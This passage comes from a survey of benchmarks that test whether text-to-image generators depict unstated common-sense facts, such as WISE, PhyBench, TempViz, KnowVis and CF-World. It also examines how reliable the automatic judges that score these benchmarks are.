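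Two of the researchers scored the pictures from the main generators. DALL-E 3 got 48.92% of the pairs right. A language model rewrites DALL-E 3's prompts by default, and when the researchers told it to leave their wording unchanged, DALL-E 3's score fell to 34.00%. Stable Diffusion XL got 24.92%, about what a generator would score by choosing one of the two outcomes at random for each picture. With 150 pairs, sampling error alone could move a score near 50% by up to 8 points either way, but DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL are 24 points apart.

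Both generators date from 2023, so these figures are out of date, but the pattern of errors is still informative. DALL-E 3 mostly succeeded with animal behavior and biology, but often failed when a familiar object was in an unusual state, such as an unlit bulb, a candle that had gone out or ice cream that had melted completely. In these cases, the most common picture of the object is the wrong one. Missing knowledge can't explain some of the failures, because the rewritten prompt already contained the right answer.

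Fu and colleagues also looked for a cause in the text encoder. Stable Diffusion models use CLIP to turn the prompt into numbers, so they measured how similar these numbers were for the two prompts in each pair. The more similar they were, the worse the generators did. If "with electricity" and "without electricity" produce almost the same numbers, the denoising network receives almost the same input and has little basis for drawing different pictures. The evidence is only a correlation, and pairs with similar wording could be harder for other reasons. But it fits the finding by Kamath and colleagues that CLIP is poor at negation. Both findings are weaker evidence about generators with a different text encoder.

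### A wider range of facts in WISE

*WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of unstated facts than those about winter trees and unlit bulbs. Its 1,000 prompts span 25 subject areas, grouped under culture, time and space, and natural science. According to *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), culture makes up 40% of the overall score, while biology, physics and chemistry make up 10% each.

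Some of the prompts require only one inference. A summer maple leaf should be green, and a candle in space should not burn, because there is no oxygen. Others require several, such as "The Statue of Liberty at 10 pm Dubai time". The statue is in New York, which is eight or nine hours behind Dubai, depending on the time of year. It is therefore early afternoon there, and the image should show daylight, although "10 pm" suggests night.

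In the original version, an automatic judge, GPT-4o, receives an explanation of the right answer with each picture. It rates consistency with that answer ($C$), realism ($R$) and aesthetic quality ($A$), each from 0 to 2. The score for the picture, called WiScore, is

$$\text{WiScore} = \frac{0.7\,C + 0.2\,R + 0.1\,A}{2}$$

A beautiful, realistic picture that gets the fact completely wrong can still score

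$$\frac{0.7 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 2}{2} = 0.3$$

An average WiScore is therefore not the share of correct pictures. GPT-4o's image generator, the best of the 22 tested, averaged 0.80, and FLUX.1-dev averaged 0.50. If every picture had looked perfect and matched the answer either fully or not at all, those averages would mean that 71% and 29% of the pictures were correct. With less attractive pictures, the same averages would mean somewhat higher shares. Either way, the difference in knowledge is larger than the two averages suggest.

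Niu and colleagues expected generators built into multimodal language models to do well because these models have learned so much from text. GPT-4o did, but most of the open models scored below generators such as FLUX.1-dev. Janus-Pro-7B, for example, averaged 0.35. Including a language model was evidently not enough to make the images reflect its knowledge.

### Riddles and omissions

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *WorldGenBench* that many WISE prompts are not really incomplete. The prompt "Einstein's favorite musical instrument" points directly at a fact, so the generator only has to look up the answer, a violin. But in an ordinary request, the user describes a scene without signaling that anything is missing.

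Distinguishing riddles from descriptions that leave something unstated is useful because a language model that rewrites prompts will detect a riddle, which makes no sense as a description until it is solved. "A farmer at the edge of a field" gives the model no such cue. But only some WISE prompts are riddles. The one about a summer maple leaf is a complete description with an unstated consequence, as are most of the prompts in Commonsense-T2I. Xu and colleagues nevertheless list both benchmarks as lacking "implicit reasoning", which is hard to accept when a prompt about an unpowered bulb requires the image generator to infer that the bulb is unlit.

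In some prompts, the place and date determine many details of the scene. One describes a farmer in the Bamiyan Valley in Afghanistan looking toward the remains of the Great Buddha in late fall 2001. The Taliban had blown up the valley's giant statues earlier that year, so the picture should show damaged, empty niches in the cliff. The farmer should also wear traditional Hazara clothing.

WorldGenBench has 1,072 prompts that leave out the deciding fact, 732 on the humanities (three for each of 244 countries and regions) and 340 on natural science. Each comes with a checklist of about ten visible details. GPT-4o drafted the prompts and checklists, and people corrected them. A picture is scored on the percentage of the listed details it shows, not on how good it looks.

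All 24 generators scored very low. GPT-4o's, again the best, averaged 24.46 on the humanities prompts and 19.61 on the science prompts. Among the open diffusion models, HiDream-I1-Full had the highest humanities average, 16.68, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had the highest science average, 7.93. These scores depend on the judge, since GPT-4o's science pictures scored 33.12 instead of 19.61 when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged them.

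The checklists combine details that a picture must get right with details that a well-informed illustrator might choose to add, and only the first kind are unstated facts in the sense used here. An intact statue in Bamiyan would contradict the prompt. But when a prompt described a honey collector in the rainforest of Gabon in 1982, GPT-4o's picture lost points for showing neither African pearwood trees nor bark ropes, although a picture with another local tree and another kind of rope would still be correct. The scores therefore don't show that three quarters of what these generators drew was wrong. Most adults would also do badly on this test from memory, so the fair comparison is with an illustrator who has time to look up Gabonese trees.

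### Physical consequences and checklists

PhyBench and PicWorld deal with what happens to objects, which is closer to what every adult knows. *PhyBench* (Meng, Shao and colleagues, 2024) contains 700 prompts, such as "an elephant and a mouse standing on either side of a seesaw", covering 31 physical situations. Each picture gets two scores. For this prompt, the scene score, from 0 to 2, records whether the elephant, the mouse and the seesaw are there, and the physics score, from 0 to 3, records whether the elephant's end is down. The separate scores distinguish failures to follow the prompt from failures to depict unstated facts.

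In mechanics, human raters gave DALL-E 3, the best of six generators, an average of 1.87 out of 2 for the scene but only 1.71 out of 3 for the physics. Chemistry was harder still, with a top physics score of 0.84. Optics was the exception, with Midjourney reaching 2.56. Meng and colleagues suggest that generators learn optics from their training pictures. This is plausible, because almost every photograph taken in sunlight has shadows in the right places, whether or not the caption mentions them, while few photographs show dry ice turning into gas.

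The researchers also had GPT-4 rewrite the prompts to include the physical result. For scenes of melting, boiling and other changes of state, DALL-E 3's physics score rose from 1.09 to 2.46, and Stable Diffusion XL's rose from 0.54 to 2.08. Both generators could therefore draw most of these results when the prompt described them.

PicWorld has 1,100 prompts, half of them about the physical world. In one, someone has left a chocolate bar on the dashboard of a car on a very hot day. In another, someone has brought a wet umbrella indoors and stood it open on a wooden floor, so there should be a puddle around it. Han, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Words and Pixels*, argue that an automatic judge may miss such details if it only gives a picture one overall mark. They divide the work into four steps:

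- A language model lists what a correct picture should show, and gives each expectation a weight of 3, 2 or 1. For a lit candle beside a plate of ice cubes, it might list rounded edges on the ice and water on the plate.
- The expectations become separate questions, such as whether the edges of the ice look rounded.
- A vision-language model answers each question from the picture and states how confident it is.
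- The system turns the answers into a score out of 10. Half of it is for physical and logical correctness, a quarter for including what the prompt requested, and a quarter for detail.

The correctness part works like a weighted checklist with a penalty. Suppose there are three expectations with weights 3, 2 and 1, and the judge is 90% confident in each answer. If the picture fails only the least important one, it gets

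$$10 \times \frac{3 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.9}{3 + 2 + 1} = 7.5$$

If a picture fails the most important requirement, the correctness part of its score drops to 1, however good the rest is. This makes sense for the umbrella example, because a detailed floor can't make up for a missing puddle. *KnowVis* also rates the correctness of the knowledge in a picture separately from how well the picture presents it.

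Of the 17 generators that Han and colleagues tested, Seedream 4.0 scored highest at 6.46, followed by Nano Banana at 6.35 and DALL-E 3 at 5.82. FLUX.1-dev scored 4.46. Part of the closed products' lead may come from language models that rewrite the prompt to include the unstated fact before the image model receives it.

The open model Bagel allows a cleaner comparison because it can either draw directly or reason in text first. Reasoning raised its overall score from 4.71 to 5.15. Its scores rose by about one point for cause and time and for states of matter, but fell slightly for mechanics. A possible explanation is that reasoning helps most when the answer is easy to put into words, such as "the chocolate has melted", and less when it depends on exact shapes and positions. This fits the results, but Han and colleagues did not test it.

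They conclude that generators find reasoning harder than knowledge, and they count scientific diagrams among the hard subjects. Their scores only partly support this. All three closed products scored higher on scientific diagrams than on the benchmark as a whole, and Nano Banana got its highest score on them. Some PicWorld prompts also state nearly everything the image should show. One places a fork to the left of a plate and a knife to the right, so swapping them would be a failure to follow instructions.

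### Seasons, ages and dates in TempViz

The winter cherry tree belongs to a group of facts that WISE samples only lightly, with 167 prompts on time. Holtermann, Krebs and Lauscher (2026), in *TempViz*, wrote 7,940 prompts in which a season, an age or a date determines how something should look. They combined 1,985 subjects and times with four different phrasings, in five categories:

- landscapes in a given season, month or time of day
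- animals at different ages, such as an alpaca that is one month old
- buildings before and after their demolition
- maps of a region in a given year
- artworks in the style of a given period

The prompts state the time and leave out what follows from it. "A landscape in January" doesn't mention snow or bare trees. Holtermann and colleagues added "in Europe" to all the landscape prompts because January is a summer month in Argentina. With a precise date such as 07/17/1899, the system also has to work out the season. One of the ages used for animals is twice their normal lifespan, and it is hard to say what a correct picture of a 40-year-old dog would look like.

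Two people judged 500 pictures from five open generators, answering separately whether each picture was free of visible flaws, showed the subject, and showed the effects of time correctly. No generator got the effects of time right in more than 75% of the pictures in any category, and maps were the hardest category. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the five, got the effects of time right most often, averaging 46%. FLUX.1-dev had by far the most pictures free of visible flaws, at 87%, but got the effects of time right in only 38%.

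The older generator's 8-point lead could easily be chance, since the sample had only about 100 pictures from each generator, or 20 per category. It doesn't show that the older generator knows more about time. But if better drawing came with better knowledge, FLUX.1-dev should have been well ahead, and it wasn't. How realistic a generator's pictures look is a poor guide to whether it will depict January correctly.

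All five generators are old open models, and the researchers ran them without a language model to rewrite the prompts. The results are therefore a good measure of the common-sense knowledge an image generator applies by itself, but not of what a current product does.

### Tests of reasoning

*R2I-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) and *T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2026) test more than everyday consequences. *R2I-Bench* includes numerical, mathematical and logical problems as well as common sense. Its example of an apple bitten and left out for more than a week requires only the knowledge that bitten apples go brown and shrivel. *T2I-ReasonBench* tests idioms, the design of images that contain text, named people and things, and science. An idiom changes the task because a literal picture of it would be wrong.

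| Benchmark | Kind of fact | Size | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues' PhyBench | Mechanics, optics, changes of state, materials | 700 prompts | Scene from 0 to 2, physics from 0 to 3 | Best physics scores from 0.84 (chemical properties) to 2.56 (optics) |
| Chen and colleagues' R2I-Bench | Seven kinds of reasoning, including common sense, cause and number | 3,068 items | Questions written for each item on agreement with the prompt, reasoning and image quality | Limited reasoning in all 16 generators |
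| Sun and colleagues' T2I-ReasonBench | Idioms, pictures with text, named entities, science | 800 prompts | A language model writes criteria for each prompt, and a vision-language model applies them | 68.3% for a model by Kou and colleagues (January 2026) |

The scales differ too much to compare scores across rows. One research team got the 68.3% with its own model, and other systems may have done better.

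Sun and colleagues found two separate problems among the 16 generators they tested. Many failed to infer what the prompt implied, which could mean that they lacked the knowledge or that they failed to apply it. Others had stronger reasoning, but their pictures still fell short of what they had apparently inferred. More knowledge would not solve this second problem, because it arises between a correct answer in text and the finished picture.

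### The tests that 2026 systems nearly pass

WISE has the best record of recent scores. It now has a new version, WISE Verified, which *RS-Gen* (2026) describes as the official update. The judge is a newer model, Qwen3.5, and it decides only whether the picture gets the knowledge right, so a pretty but wrong picture no longer earns 0.3. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. These are some of the results on the new one:

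| System | Score out of 100 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nemotron image model with a GPT-6 agent | 91.5 | *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* |
| GPT Image 2 with the GenDAG agent | 89.3 | Bai and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 with the GenDAG agent | 88.7 | Bai and colleagues |
| Nano Banana Pro | 88.1 | Bai and colleagues |
| GPT Image 2 | 82.6 | Bai and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 with prompt rewriting | 71.3 | Bai and colleagues |
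| FLUX.2 Dev | 56.5 | *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* |
| Nemotron image model alone | 46.3 | *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 alone | 45.9 | Bai and colleagues |

The two sources, *GenDAG* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), appeared in November 2026. Here, an agent is a language model that plans the work, looks things up where needed, writes the prompt and checks the picture.

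Complete systems have nearly solved WISE, but open generators working alone are still far from it. The Nemotron image model's score rose from 46.3 to 91.5 without any change to the part that draws. It could therefore already draw most of the pictures it had got wrong, at least with several attempts and a language model directing it. Nano Banana Pro still gets about one prompt in eight wrong. In the results that *RS-Gen* lists, the model scores lowest on time and biology, at about 82% each, and highest on space, at 93%.

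Current products may do even better. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* gives release dates of November 2025 for Nano Banana Pro and April 2026 for GPT Image 2, and the companies that make them have both released newer models since.

WorldGenBench is far from solved. *ToolArtist* (2026) reports that Nano Banana Pro scores 28.62 out of 100 on its humanities prompts, though the model gets 0.87 on WISE in the same comparison. A generator can evidently answer most of WISE's riddles and still leave out most of the details on a WorldGenBench checklist. Some of those details are optional, so part of the gap does not reflect errors.

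T2I-CoReBench, which Bai and colleagues used to compare several kinds of reasoning, falls between these extremes. On prompts that need common sense, GPT Image 2 scored 80.18 and Nano Banana Pro scored 84.37. GPT Image 2 scored only 55.05 when it had to reconstruct an earlier scene from the traces it left.

One of Bai and colleagues' prompts describes the remains of a snowman without mentioning the snowman: a puddle on a lawn with three stones in it, and a scarf hanging from a nearby fence. It requests a picture of the time before the snowman melted. Qwen-Image-2.1 drew the melted remains. GPT Image 2 drew the snowman, but added a fourth stone and left a second scarf on the fence. Its image gets the main unstated fact right, but it has two errors because the stones and scarf in the prompt are the snowman's own. Moving those objects back to where they came from would avoid both.

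Researchers who want to find the limits of the best models choose tasks those models fail, so scores on a new benchmark almost always start low. On *GenOlympiad* (October 2026), Nano Banana Pro has the highest strict score of the image models compared without outside help, at 23.9 out of 100. Such a low score doesn't mean that generators have become worse, because progress has to be measured on a single test over time. Under the old WISE rules, GPT-Image-1 scored 0.80 and Nano Banana later scored 0.89.

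The figures above for Commonsense-T2I, PicWorld, TempViz and PhyBench are for generators from 2025 or earlier. Current products would probably do much better on the unlit bulb and the melted chocolate, given the progress on WISE, because these facts are simpler than many in WISE. But Commonsense-T2I gives credit only when both pictures in a pair are right, so a system that got 88% of single pictures right would get only about 77% of the pairs if the errors were independent.

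### Few questions about calendars, counts and order

These benchmarks mostly test consequences and general knowledge. Numbers are not among the five categories in Commonsense-T2I or the six subjects for which WISE reports scores. TempViz has thousands of prompts with dates, but no calendar pages. WISE does include some questions about relative position, PicWorld has diagrams in which the number of parts matters, such as a water molecule, and R2I-Bench has a category for numerical reasoning. *GenOlympiad* scores quantity and precision separately. But a system could score about 90% on WISE and still be unable to draw a correct calendar page for February 2027.

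The neglect comes partly from how researchers build the tests. Each Commonsense-T2I item needs two similar prompts with contrasting answers. Every ordinary hand has five fingers, so no second prompt can reveal whether a generator draws five by default. Researchers can get around this by changing a rule of the world, as *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) does, but the item then tests something other than everyday knowledge.

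Calendars would suit the paired design well. The prompts "a calendar page for February 2027" and "a calendar page for February 2028" differ by one digit, but February 2027 has 28 days and starts on a Monday, while February 2028 has 29 and starts on a Tuesday. A generator that always draws the same February would fail at least one of them. Paired prompts could also test order. The two prompts for the car pedals could form one pair, which would count as correct only if both pictures had the brake on the left.

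Calendars are also hard to mark. A judge needs one question to tell whether a bulb is lit, but must check 28 dates on a page for February 2027, and a ten-item checklist would miss most of the possible errors. A program that reads the numerals and compares them with the correct grid would be more suitable than a vision-language model, which can miscount. Researchers already mark Sudokus this way, and the same method would be enough for calendars.

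## How far the benchmark scores can be trusted

Most of the benchmark scores above come from automatic judges, which make mistakes. *KnowVis*, published in November 2026, is a good case for studying these mistakes because it compared its judge with people in unusual detail.

### A checklist for each picture

The first part of the benchmark has 1,622 cases, each about a single fact, such as what a Japanese torii gate looks like. The second has 550 open-ended cases that often combine several facts. In one, the image must show an adult and a child pushing on opposite sides of a door that stays still, with arrows showing the forces.

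Each case has a checklist of yes-or-no items. For the prompt "Draw a torii gate at the entrance of a traditional Japanese shrine", there are three required items:

- The picture contains a gate with two pillars and a crossbar.
- The gate looks like a torii and not, for example, a Chinese archway.
- The surroundings look like the approach to a shrine.

In the single-fact part, a picture passes only if it satisfies every required item. With $r_i = 1$ for a passed item and 0 for a failed one, the score for a case with $n$ required items is

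$$S = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$$

A sample of 50 cases had 288 required items, or nearly six per case. A generator that got each item right 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about 53% of six-item cases, because passing requires getting every item right. The open-ended part gives partial credit, since its knowledge score is the share of required items that the picture satisfies. People also rate these pictures for image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction.

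The researchers tested ten generators on 240 of the single-fact cases, using pictures from April 2026. Nano Banana 2 came first, and it also led on knowledge in the open-ended part. Midjourney V7 made attractive pictures but came last on single facts. The generators got objects right more often than labels, formulas, arrows or the relations between objects. KlingAI developed the benchmark and also makes Kling Image 3.0 Omni, which came ninth, so there is no sign that the company favored its own product.

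Nano Banana 2 had web and image search switched on, so its lead doesn't show how much the image model knows by itself. The single-fact part also has only 33 prompts like "a lightbulb without electricity", which describe a situation and leave the model to recall the relevant fact. Another 1,322 name the relevant concept, as with the torii gate, and 267 require reasoning.

### How many errors the judge misses

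The judge is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. People marked 480 pictures from six generators using the same checklists, and the judge agreed with them on 94.51% of the items. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people passed about 79% of the items, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them on about 79%.

Two other figures are more informative. Recall is the share of the errors marked by people that the judge also caught, and precision is the share of the judge's reported errors that people had marked too. Recall was 80.22% and precision was 92.07%. For every 100 real errors, the judge therefore catches about 80 and reports

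$$\frac{80.22}{0.9207} \approx 87$$

errors in total, about 7 of them false alarms. The researchers also ran the same judge again and tried two others:

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Errors reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.22% | 92.07% | 87 |
| The same model, second run | 74.44% | 83.63% | 89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.41% | 86.74% | 85 |
| GPT 5.5 | 69.11% | 86.03% | 80 |

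All four runs undercounted errors, so pass rates came out too high. Exact counts can be worked out from the published percentages for whole pictures. People marked 297 of the 480 pictures as failures, a pass rate of 38.1%, while the main judge marked 266, a pass rate of 44.6%. The main judge may be a little less accurate than these figures suggest, because the researchers had refined its instructions on half of the 480 cases.

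People also disagree with each other. When five people independently marked the 288 required items in the sample, all five agreed on 82.64% of them. The published vote counts show that the average person matched the majority on 95% of the items, about as often as the judge matched the human labels for the 480 pictures. But individuals caught 92% of the errors that the majority marked, compared with 80% for the judge. The 95% and 92% figures are slightly inflated because each person's own vote counted toward the majority.

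The judge tends to overlook duplicates, passing an item once it finds one correct example even if there are also wrong ones. This matters for calendars and hands. A calendar page with two 17ths, for example, could pass an item that requires a 17th. Its verdicts also matched people's less often on relations between objects (89.28%) than on items overall, which makes it less reliable in an area where generators often fail.

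### Why the rankings hold up better than the scores

*KnowVis* ranked the generators in much the same order whichever judge it used. The top two never changed, no generator moved by more than two places, and the rank correlation with the original order was between 0.93 and 0.94. In a smaller check, people corrected the judge's errors in 50 pictures from five generators, and only the second- and third-place generators swapped positions.

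A simple calculation helps explain this stability. The main judge passed 15% of the pictures that people failed, and 93% of the pictures that people passed. If these rates are the same for every generator, one with a true pass rate $p$ gets a measured pass rate of

$$q = 0.93p + 0.15(1-p)$$

A generator with a true rate of 30% then scores about 38%, and one with a true rate of 80% scores about 77%. The judge's errors shrink the gap between them from 50 points to 39 but don't change their order.

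*GENIUS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another benchmark, where a second judge changed the scores but left the generators' ranking mostly the same. The explanation fails if a judge scores some generators more harshly than others, as happened with GenEval, an older benchmark.

### Scores that compare a picture only with its prompt

Older automatic scores compare the whole picture with the prompt, without a checklist. CLIPScore uses CLIP to turn the picture and the prompt each into a list of numbers, then measures how similar the two lists are. VQAScore gives a vision-language model the picture and the question "Does this image show {prompt}?", and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes".

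Neither CLIPScore nor VQAScore works well for unstated facts. *KnowVis* compared both with the share of items that human raters passed, using a rank correlation on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In formal science, which includes mathematics, CLIPScore had a correlation of −0.09 and VQAScore 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the benchmark's own judge. The two older scores did only slightly better in natural science and human civilization, the other two areas, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.16.

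The prompt doesn't contain the fact that decides whether the picture is correct. For example, "a cherry tree in winter" doesn't say that the tree should be bare, so a picture of one blossoming in the snow closely matches the words. It might even score higher than a correct picture, because a bare tree is harder to recognize as a cherry.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to VQAScore. The researchers ran it with a model small enough to fit on a laptop, while their own judge was a leading commercial model that also received background notes and reference pictures. The notes and pictures explain little of the difference, because removing them and the subject category lowered the judge's agreement with people only from 94.51% to 92.49%. Most of the difference probably comes from precise questions and a stronger model.

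### Judges that cannot read clocks or calendars

A judge also needs the skill it is testing. *Lost in Time* (Saxena, Gema and Minervini, 2025) tested seven vision-language models on 62 pictures of analog clocks and on ten yearly calendars, with six questions about each calendar. Gemini 2.0 did best on the clocks but read only 22.58% exactly right. All seven models misread a simple clock showing 2:00. OpenAI's o1 answered 80% of the calendar questions correctly, but no other model reached 50%. The models did better on questions about well-known holidays than on questions such as which date is the 153rd day of the year.

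The test was small and the models are old, but models still have difficulty with analog clocks. Humans scored 90.7% at reading them in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, while the best model in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* scored 50.1%.

More recent models still have trouble with less common times. Güzelant and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a specialized clock reader check clocks that their own generator had drawn:

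| Reader | Clocks judged correct, quarter hours | Clocks judged correct, other times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| Specialized clock reader | 77.7% | 77.6% |

With the specialized reader, the generator scored equally well on both kinds of time. The drop of about 20 points with GPT-5.6 therefore probably came mostly from misreading, although no human readers checked the second set. Cazzaniga's test of 10:10 clocks also used AI readers and times that were not quarter hours, but it allowed larger errors in the angles of the hands, so small misreadings mattered less.

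These errors lower a generator's score, whereas the judge in *KnowVis* raised scores, perhaps because the tasks differ. A model that has to read the time without knowing the right answer will seldom arrive at it by accident, so most misreadings count against the generator. A model that only has to confirm a given answer can overlook an error, which raises the score.

Some judges also have trouble reading direction, which matters in tests of left-right order. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested commercial models on charts of symbols that point in different directions. In fast mode, GPT read 97.0% correctly and Gemini 43.0%. Gemini's score rose to 64.4% in thinking mode.

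For calendars, even a good reader may not be good enough. If a judge misread 2% of the date cells, independently, it would find at least one mistake in

$$1 - 0.98^{28} \approx 43\%$$

of perfect pages for February 2027. The judge shouldn't have to work out the right dates either. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), language models that had received extra training on dates and times still got only 36.6% to 45.2% of one set of text questions exactly right. The strongest models may do much better, but these results are another reason to mark calendars with a program.

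### Generators that outgrow the benchmark

A judge that works well when a benchmark is released can become unreliable as generators change. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this benchmark drift in *GenEval 2*. The best-documented case is the benchmark they studied, GenEval, whose 553 short prompts test instruction following rather than unstated facts.

GenEval's judge combines CLIP with a program that detects objects and learned to do so from photographs. When the benchmark was new, the judge matched people on 83% of the pictures. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgments on pictures from eight generators and found growing differences. These are some of the scores without prompt rewriting:

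| Generator | GenEval's judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's judge became too strict. In one case, it failed to recognize a dining table that Bagel had drawn, apparently because the table didn't look like those in the judge's training photographs, which mostly show tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people. *EPIC* (2026) found the same tendency with newer pictures. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 pictures that GenEval's judge had failed.

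The judge also misranked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, putting it third of these five models, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people put it first. With prompt rewriting, people gave it 96.7%, so the benchmark had almost no room left to measure progress, although the model's low official score had hidden this.

Kamath and colleagues built a harder successor, GenEval 2, with 800 prompts such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The best generator got 85.3% of the individual parts right but only 35.8% of the whole prompts. The judge answers a separate question about each part, following *TIFA* (2023), which scored pictures with 25,000 questions about 4,000 prompts. Separate questions also seem to keep the scores accurate for longer. With a single question about the whole prompt, older vision-language models became less accurate on generators released after them, and the decline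 was smaller with one question per part.

Some of the new benchmark's prompts are also becoming too easy. *CAST* (2026) reports that by September 2026, FLUX.2-dev was scoring at least 0.95 on 150 of the 800 prompts.

Benchmark scores are less trustworthy when developers have trained the generator on the judge's verdicts, because the generator can learn to exploit that judge's particular weaknesses. As a safeguard, *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses a second, unrelated judge to answer the same GenEval 2 questions, which helps only if the two judges make different mistakes.

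### Prompts with more than one right answer

Even a perfect reader of images can't score one reliably if the prompt leaves the correct answer unclear. In *KnowVis*, people removed prompts that an automatic filter had accepted, including "Show clock faces for Tokyo and Los Angeles in the morning". This could mean morning in both cities, or morning in one with the other clock showing the same moment. Another prompt asked for the "most reasonable posture" of a person moving freely in the Dead Sea, who could be floating, standing or walking. Commonsense-T2I removed doubtful items for the same reason.

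Removing ambiguous prompts makes the scores more reliable but less like everyday use, since users do write them. Some ambiguity also remains in the checklists. For example, the item about the approach to a shrine refers to a path, with forest or wooden buildings. The torii at Itsukushima stands in the sea, so a strict judge might fail an accurate picture of it that shows only water in the background.

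People also disagree more about the quality of open-ended pictures. For the second part of the benchmark, three people rated each picture from 1 to 5. Their first ratings were identical in 57.02% of cases and differed by two points or more in 12.81%. The raters could see the judge's findings, which may have influenced how satisfied they were with a picture.

How researchers combine human ratings can also change how closely automatic scores appear to match them. *SANEval* (2026) compared its automatic scores with four people's ratings of 500 pictures. The correlation was 0.222 when the researchers rounded each picture's average rating to a whole number, but only 0.104 when they didn't. Researchers who claim that an automatic judge agrees with people therefore need to specify who the people were, what they were asked and how agreement was calculated.

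### The missing comparison with illustrators

It is hard to find a benchmark for which illustrators have drawn the same prompts as the generators. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) involved artists more than most. Professional artists helped write its 1,000 prompts, and 80 annotators from art academies marked pictures to train the judge. But the published comparison covers 18 generators and no human artists.

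Without a comparison to human work, a low score is hard to interpret. GPT Image 2 had the highest overall score on Qwen-Image-Bench, about 65 out of 100. On anatomy, physical logic, animals and contact between objects, even the best generators scored below 44. These may be serious weaknesses, but strict markers might also give many professional illustrations much less than 100. People score only 90.7% on ClockBench, although almost every adult can read a clock.

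The gap matters little for common facts, such as the number of fingers on a hand, but more for specialized ones. Many people outside Japan, for example, would probably draw a torii gate with only one crossbar. A generator that fails on such a prompt may still get more of these facts right than the average person would. The scores can therefore be used to compare generators with each other, but not to measure how far any of them falls short of a human illustrator.

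A proper baseline would include both adults drawing from memory and professionals working with references. An automatic judge would also need to be compared with human judges on these drawings, because the existing checks used generated pictures. A cheaper first step would be to ask adults about the checklist facts in words, such as whether a bulb without electricity is lit or how many crossbars a torii has. Researchers could then report separate scores for the facts that nearly everyone knows.

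## Tests in worlds with altered rules

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a glass of water with ice cubes, and it draws the ice floating. It may have learned that ice is less dense than water, or it may have copied how iced water usually looks in photographs. The picture is correct either way, so it can't show which explanation is right. The same is true of many pictures that score well on ordinary-world benchmarks.

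A counterfactual prompt changes a rule of the real world and asks for a picture consistent with the change. Such prompts help distinguish applying a rule from repeating a habit. If the prompt describes a world in which ice is heavier than water, a generator that applies the rule draws the ice cubes at the bottom of the glass, while one that follows habit still draws them at the top. Requests for clocks showing times other than 10:10 exposed a habit in much the same way, though without changing any rule.

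### Three versions of each scenario

In June 2026, *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* introduced CF-World, a benchmark of 1,092 scenarios. The title refers to a story attributed to the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A turkey learns that the farmer's arrival means food, and expects food again on Thanksgiving, when the farmer kills it. Each scenario has three prompts:

- The ordinary prompt describes a scene under the real rule.
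- The stated-outcome prompt changes the rule and describes what the picture should show as a result.
- The unstated-outcome prompt changes the rule in the same way but leaves out the result.

In one scenario, a person wades in a swimming pool. With the ordinary prompt, the person's legs should be in the water. In the other two prompts, the water's surface tension is infinitely strong. Surface tension lets some insects stand on a pond, so the person should be walking on top of the water. The stated-outcome prompt includes this result, and the unstated-outcome prompt leaves the generator to work it out. Most of the ten generators shown in the paper drew the ordinary pool correctly but got the altered one wrong, often by showing the person in the water as usual. The word "wading" may have contributed, because it normally means walking with one's legs in the water.

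The rules come from middle-school physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 3,000 candidate scenarios, and the researchers kept the 36.4% that at least two of five reviewers approved. Most of the rejected scenarios had results that would be unclear in a picture or did not follow from the changed rule.

### Scoring and the threshold

An automatic judge answers questions about each picture, giving between 0 and 1 for each. The questions cover image quality ($q$), the result that the prompt requires ($r$), and whether the rest of the scene fits the rule ($c$). The score is a weighted average:

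$$S = \frac{w_q\,q + w_r\,r + w_c\,c}{w_q + w_r + w_c}$$

The weight for quality is between 1 and 3, for the required result between 12 and 16, and for the rest of the scene between 7 and 9. If a generator responds to an altered rule with a flawless picture of an ordinary pool, it should get 1 for quality and 0 for everything else. Its score is then at most

$$\frac{3}{3+12+7} \approx 0.14$$

If the ordinary picture scores below 0.5, both altered-rule scores for that scenario also become 0. The reasoning is that an altered picture that happens to look right means little if the generator cannot draw a recognizable person in an ordinary pool. People marked 150 ordinary pictures as recognizable or not, and the researchers chose 0.5 because it matched 94% of those answers, more than any other threshold they tried.

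### Two drops with different meanings

These are some of the scores from one of the two judges, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL:

| Generator | Real rule | Altered rule, outcome stated | Altered rule, outcome unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Bagel with reasoning | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
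| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
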